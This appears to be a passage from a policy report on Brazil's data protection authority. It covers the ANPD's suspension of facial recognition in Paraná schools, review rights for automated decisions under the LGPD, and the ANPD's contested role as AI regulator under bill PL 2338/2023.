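In August 2026 the head of inspection suspended the system. ANPD's *Despacho Decisório nº 2/2026/SFI* (2026) covered all processing of biometric data for taking attendance, including by the state's contractors, and gave the state ten working days to prove it had stopped. The state had to list the databases and explain how it had blocked further use, but the order did not require it to delete them. Keeping the databases preserves evidence for a sanction case but leaves the children's biometric data in storage. The system could have kept each student's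 data for 14 years, according to SC Media's *Brazil's data authority orders halt to facial recognition in Paraná schools* (2026).

On 3 December, Queiroz reported that the inspectors had found five groups of irregularities, including the lack of an adequate legal ground and obstruction of the inspection. The state relied on a resolution by its education department, which the ANPD considered insufficient for processing children's biometrics.

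The state also failed to show that it needed the technology. It argued that facial recognition saved teachers time, but produced no study to support this. Its own resolution let teachers take attendance by hand when the system or the internet failed, so a less intrusive method was already available. Its impact report did not adequately show that the security controls worked, that the algorithm was reliable or that the state supervised its suppliers.

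The ANPD has opened a sanction case, and the state has until 15 December 2026 to present its defence. Since the agency cannot fine a public body, the result is likely to be a warning or a corrective order. The suspension has probably had more effect than any sanction will, but it came almost 20 months after the inspection began. The state took about six months to answer the ANPD's questions. The agency then took another 13 to issue the order, and the state seems to have kept scanning children in the meantime. The ANPD had taken about ten weeks in the Tools for Humanity case.

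Queiroz also points out that Paraná is privatising Celepar, the state technology company that managed the contract. If the government could not show that it controlled the data while it owned the company, it may find this harder after privatisation.

### Asking for a review of an automated decision

Article 20 of the LGPD gives people the right to ask a company to review any decision that affects their interests if the company made it solely by automated processing of personal data. This includes profiles of their work, spending, credit or personality. For example, if a bank's model scores a loan applicant and the app refuses him with no employee involved, he can ask the bank to review the refusal. If an employee makes the final decision after looking at the score, the bank can argue that Article 20 does not apply.

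He can also ask for clear information about the criteria and procedures the bank used. The bank may withhold trade secrets, but the ANPD may then audit the system for discrimination, for instance by checking whether the model refuses Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. Article 20 provides for this audit only when the bank withholds information on grounds of secrecy, although the ANPD could still use its general inspection powers if the bank explains its criteria.

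The 2018 law required a person to carry out the review. The provisional measure that created the ANPD in December 2018 removed that requirement. Congress restored it in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, arguing that it would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and reduce the supply of credit. Congress did not override the veto.

The bank can therefore answer the man's request by running the software again. This may help him if the first decision used a wrong income figure that he has since corrected. If the fault is in the model, a second run on the same data will probably give the same answer.

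The ANPD held a public consultation on AI and automated decisions and summarised the responses in Technical Note 12/2025. The note is a step towards a rule and does not bind companies. The rule, still unfinished in October 2026, could clarify how much human involvement exempts a decision from Article 20 and how much a bank has to explain. The ANPD would have a weaker case for making human review compulsory, because the president vetoed that requirement and Congress let the veto stand.

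### Studies and the sandbox

The ANPD also publishes the Technology Radar, a series of studies on new technologies, including generative AI and deepfakes. The studies are not binding, but they can influence enforcement. In the Paraná case, the inspectors drew on the study of biometrics and facial recognition through an earlier analysis of football clubs that scan fans' faces. The study identifies problems such as companies reusing data for new purposes, collecting it without telling people and relying on consent where it is unsuitable. It also warns that facial recognition can reproduce social and racial bias. Following the study's advice does not guarantee approval, but companies can use it to see what inspectors are likely to ask.

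The agency's regulatory sandbox for AI is more practical. Its first cycle began on 18 March 2026 with three companies, Metatext, Synapse AI and Prevvine. The aim is to test transparency and explainability, meaning whether a company can tell people how an AI system uses their data and explain its results in terms they can understand. The man with the refused loan would need both to challenge the bank's decision.

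A trial with three companies can show the ANPD where an explanation fails in practice, what it costs to produce and whether a draft requirement is workable, but not how common these problems are in Brazil. Companies that agree to a regulator's supervision are probably more willing to comply than average, and a method that works for them may not suit a developer the size of Meta or X. The results are therefore more useful for drafting the AI rule than for predicting how well companies will follow it.

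The ANPD also plans to set up its own AI centre. If it can recruit the specialists for the centre, the agency could rely less on outside consultants and test systems more thoroughly than its inspectors tested Grok.

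## Would the AI bill make the ANPD Brazil's AI regulator?

The AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would make the ANPD Brazil's AI regulator only in part. The ANPD would write general rules for AI, coordinate the other federal regulators and act alone in areas that none of them covers. Agencies such as Anvisa, the health regulator, would keep control of AI in their own sectors. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, but there is no sign that the Chamber of Deputies had voted on it by early December 2026.

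### What the bill would do

In 2022 the president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a committee of jurists to draft a replacement for several earlier AI bills, according to a Senado Federal transcript. He introduced the result as PL 2338/2023. The bill sorts AI systems into risk classes by their impact on people's lives and fundamental rights, and sets different rules for each class, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. It would ban a few uses. Companies with high-risk systems would have to assess the likely effects on people's rights and provide human oversight. A person affected by such a system could ask for an explanation, contest the result and request human review. This goes beyond Article 20 of the LGPD, which lets a company review a decision by running its software again.

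Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, lists four senators who opposed the bill. By passing it, the Senate also archived seven other AI bills. One was PL 21/2020, which the Chamber had already passed, according to RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. PL 21/2020 left AI mostly to the existing sector regulators, so the Chamber has already approved a plan with no central AI regulator, although many of its members have changed since.

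### What the ANPD asked for

The ANPD began arguing for a central role soon after Pacheco introduced the bill. It published a preliminary analysis in July 2023 and Technical Note 16/2023 in October. In the note, the ANPD proposed that it would be the central regulator, the executive would make AI policy, sector agencies would regulate their own markets, and an advisory council would provide outside views.

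On 24 April 2024 Senator Eduardo Gomes, the bill's rapporteur, presented a draft with a similar structure that let the government choose the coordinating authority. The ANPD responded in May with its *PL 2338* (2024), a set of proposed amendments in which it called itself the most suitable body to lead.

The ANPD wanted to be the only body that could impose the new law's penalties, and to have the final say within the government on what the law meant. Its powers over AI would prevail where they overlapped with another agency's. In return, it would have to consult sector regulators before making rules for their sectors and before imposing the most serious penalties on companies they supervise.

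The ANPD argued that a single interpreter would make the law more predictable for companies and keep people's rights the same across sectors. This argument works well for rights such as explanation and review, which patients and bank customers need equally. It is weaker for technical standards, since an acceptable error rate in a fraud filter could be dangerous in a medical device.

The ANPD also wanted the law to guarantee the authority's independence, with fixed terms for its directors and no ministry above it, because it would have to regulate the government's own use of AI. It proposed that public bodies carry out an impact assessment before using biometric systems, because their use is high-risk. It objected to a clause that would have let the government make exceptions to the ban on processing data about race by regulation, without a new law.

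Another proposal would have removed the draft's list of high-risk uses, which included recruitment, self-driving vehicles and border control. The ANPD preferred general criteria, such as how many people a system affects and whether the harm is reversible. The authority could then have published lists of uses that were or were not high-risk. This would have made the rules easier to adapt to new technology, but companies would have had less certainty until the lists came out, and the ANPD would have had more discretion.

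In June 2024 Gomes presented a new draft that named the ANPD as coordinator. In May the agency had formally asked only that the government choose an authority within 180 days. The Senate accepted several of the agency's smaller changes. The text it passed defines AI to include systems that generate content, and refers to "abusive or unlawful" discrimination, because a system can sort people into groups without treating anyone unfairly. But the Senate kept a list of high-risk uses, did not give the ANPD the exclusive power to punish, and gave it much less authority over the other regulators than it had wanted.

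### How the regulators would share the work

The SIA in the Senate text consists of the ANPD, the federal sector regulators, a permanent council where they cooperate, and a committee of experts and scientists. The ANPD would work with the other members to issue binding general rules, for example on how people exercise their rights and how companies assess a system's impact. Sector regulators would keep their powers to make rules and impose sanctions, and would settle technical questions in their own markets. Gomes's April draft also required the coordinator to give a nonbinding opinion when a sector regulator was making rules.

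Where no sector regulator exists, the ANPD would have full power to make rules, inspect and punish. The cap on fines would be similar to the LGPD's. In May 2024, the ANPD tried to remove the clause on full power because it thought the clause would create a second category of partial power, and regulators would struggle to tell which kind applied.

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI tool that reads chest X-rays and marks possible tumours. It would probably count as high-risk, because the bill's list includes AI that helps with medical diagnosis if there is a risk to patients' physical safety. Anvisa already regulates medical software, so it would decide how accurate the tool had to be and what tests the company had to run. The ANPD's general rules would cover the impact assessment and how patients could get an explanation or human review. The ANPD would also keep its powers under the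 LGPD, so it could investigate whether the company had a legal ground for training on X-rays linked to patients, which are sensitive data.

Suppose the tool misses more tumours in women because the company trained it mostly on men's X-rays. Anvisa could treat this as a defect in a medical device, while the ANPD could treat it as discrimination or as a failure of the impact assessment. Under the ANPD's May 2024 proposal, only the ANPD could have imposed a penalty under the AI law. Under the Senate text, Anvisa could act too, and the two agencies would have to agree on which should lead. The council is meant for such cases, but each member would have its own powers, and they might take a long time to agree.

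If the same company sold software that scored prospective tenants for landlords, the ANPD would probably act alone, because no federal agency regulates residential rentals.

### Why the government sent a second bill

Brazil's constitution lets only the president introduce certain bills, including those that create federal bodies or give them new duties, but a senator introduced PL 2338/2023. If the ANPD fined a company under it, the company could therefore argue in court that the agency had never validly received the power to impose the fine. The Supreme Court has held that the president's signature does not cure this kind of defect.

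On 8 December 2025 Lula's government sent Congress its own bill to create the SIA. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) describes it as a complement to PL 2338/2023. The new bill mainly changes the system's legal basis. Developers' duties would still come from the Senate's bill, but the institutions that enforce them would come from a bill that the president had the right to propose.

This makes the ANPD's role easier to defend in court, but Congress now has to pass both bills or merge them. If it passed only the Senate's bill, developers would have new duties but could dispute the ANPD's right to enforce them. If it passed only the government's bill, the ANPD would coordinate a system of AI regulation without the main law it is supposed to apply.

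### Delay in the Chamber

Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, set up a special committee on the bill in April 2025 through Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025). The committee's schedule, Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), listed Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, the deputy who writes its report. Ribeiro was to deliver the report by 25 November, with votes to follow in November and December.

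The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September, according to a report by Data Privacy Brasil (2025). Ribeiro had said he would put the bill to a vote before the end of the year, but the committee did not vote on it in 2025, as Correio Braziliense's *IA pode gerar novo embate entre os Poderes* (2025) reported.

In June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still working on the report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate first. The Senate's agreement matters because if the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can accept the changes or restore its own version. Without an agreement, the deputies could spend months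 on amendments that the senators then reject.

By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Meanwhile, companies had to follow the electoral court's strict requirements for AI in the 2026 campaign. On 1 October, the Chamber was still discussing the bill, which had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

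*Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) reports that the bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, after the elections. It also notes that the bill would require AI developers to pay copyright holders. Publishers and AI companies have much to dispute in that requirement, which is unrelated to the ANPD, and their dispute could delay the whole bill, including the SIA.

In early December the Chamber passed a different technology bill, which could put Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special antitrust rules (The Rio Times, *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill*, 2026). That bill now goes to the Senate. The deputies were evidently able to pass contested technology legislation after the elections, so the AI bill is probably delayed more by disagreement over its content than by a lack of time.

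The current Chamber's term ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, bills from the Senate and the president survive into the next term, so neither AI bill would lapse. Special committees end with the term, however, so a new Chamber might need a new committee and a new rapporteur, who could propose a different role for the ANPD.

### Who should regulate AI?

ANATEL, the telecommunications regulator, has also sought the job, citing its staff, technical experience and regional offices. Its general regulation of telecommunications services, Resolution 777/2025, already includes principles for the use of AI.

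ANATEL's argument about staff was stronger when the ANPD was a small office in the Presidency. The ANPD has grown a lot since then, although most of its people are on loan or temporary. ANATEL's engineers would be useful, but ANATEL mainly regulates companies that need its authorisation to operate. AI developers normally need no licence, and the ANPD already regulates companies that do not need its permission. Regional offices also help more with inspecting antennas and equipment than with examining a model run on servers abroad. ANATEL would in any case keep its authority over AI in telecommunications under the SIA.

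The ANPD's main qualification is its experience of protecting the same rights across very different sectors. It has to apply one data protection law to schools, banks, hospitals and social networks, and to the government when it breaks that law. Its order against Meta also gave it some credibility as a body that would confront a large AI developer. Digital rights groups have tended to support the ANPD as coordinator for these reasons.

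One objection is that AI can do serious damage without using personal data. For example, an AI system that controls a city's water supply may fail and cut off thousands of homes, even if it processes no data about the residents. The LGPD gives the ANPD no power over such a system, and enforcing that law doesn't give the agency experience with one. Supporters can reply that the bill would grant the ANPD this power and that it could rely on the sector regulators' knowledge.

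This works fairly well for water or electricity, but not for general-purpose AI models, which can write code, give medical advice and produce election propaganda, and which belong to no single sector. Gomes's April draft mentioned the harm such models could do to cybersecurity and elections. If no sector regulator is responsible for the developer, the job falls to the ANPD, which would have the most power in the area where it has the least relevant experience. It would need a lot of new expertise, because data protection lawyers cannot judge whether a model could help someone break into a computer network.

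Critics also worry about making one body responsible for both protecting personal data and promoting innovation. A hospital that wants to train a model on patient records might get encouragement from the ANPD's AI staff and resistance from its data protection staff, and the same board would have to choose. The LGPD already lists innovation among its foundations, and the ANPD runs a sandbox for AI companies and weighs companies' interests against people's rights whenever it assesses legitimate interest. But weighing a company's interest in a particular case is different from having a duty to help the industry grow. The ANPD's 2023 model is better because it leaves the promotion of AI to the executive and lets the ANPD concentrate on regulation.

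Business groups have tended to prefer sector regulators and self-regulation. In September 2024 the Senate committee held a hearing on self-regulation with Brazil's National Confederation of Industry and two policy organisations from Washington, according to the Senado Federal record. Gomes's April draft had partly adopted this view and would have withheld full regulatory power from the coordinator in areas with an accredited self-regulatory body. The ANPD objected that self-regulation should add to public regulation, not block it. The agency was right to resist this clause, since companies could otherwise have escaped the coordinator's full powers by setting up their own body.

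Industry has a better argument about overlap. In May 2026 Jornal Empresas & Negócios warned that the bill could make regulation less predictable, despite promising the opposite. The maker of the X-ray tool would have to deal with both Anvisa and the ANPD, and might receive conflicting instructions. The ANPD's proposal for a single final interpreter would have reduced this problem, but it would also have weakened the sector regulators that many companies prefer.

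Others want a new agency for AI alone. It could hire engineers from the start, would have no data protection role to conflict with its AI work, and would not treat every problem as a question about personal data. But it would probably take years to build, as the ANPD did. The president would also have to propose it, and Lula's government has chosen to build on the ANPD. The ANPD would still be responsible for the personal data that companies use to train and run their models, so the maker of the X-ray tool could have to answer to three regulators.
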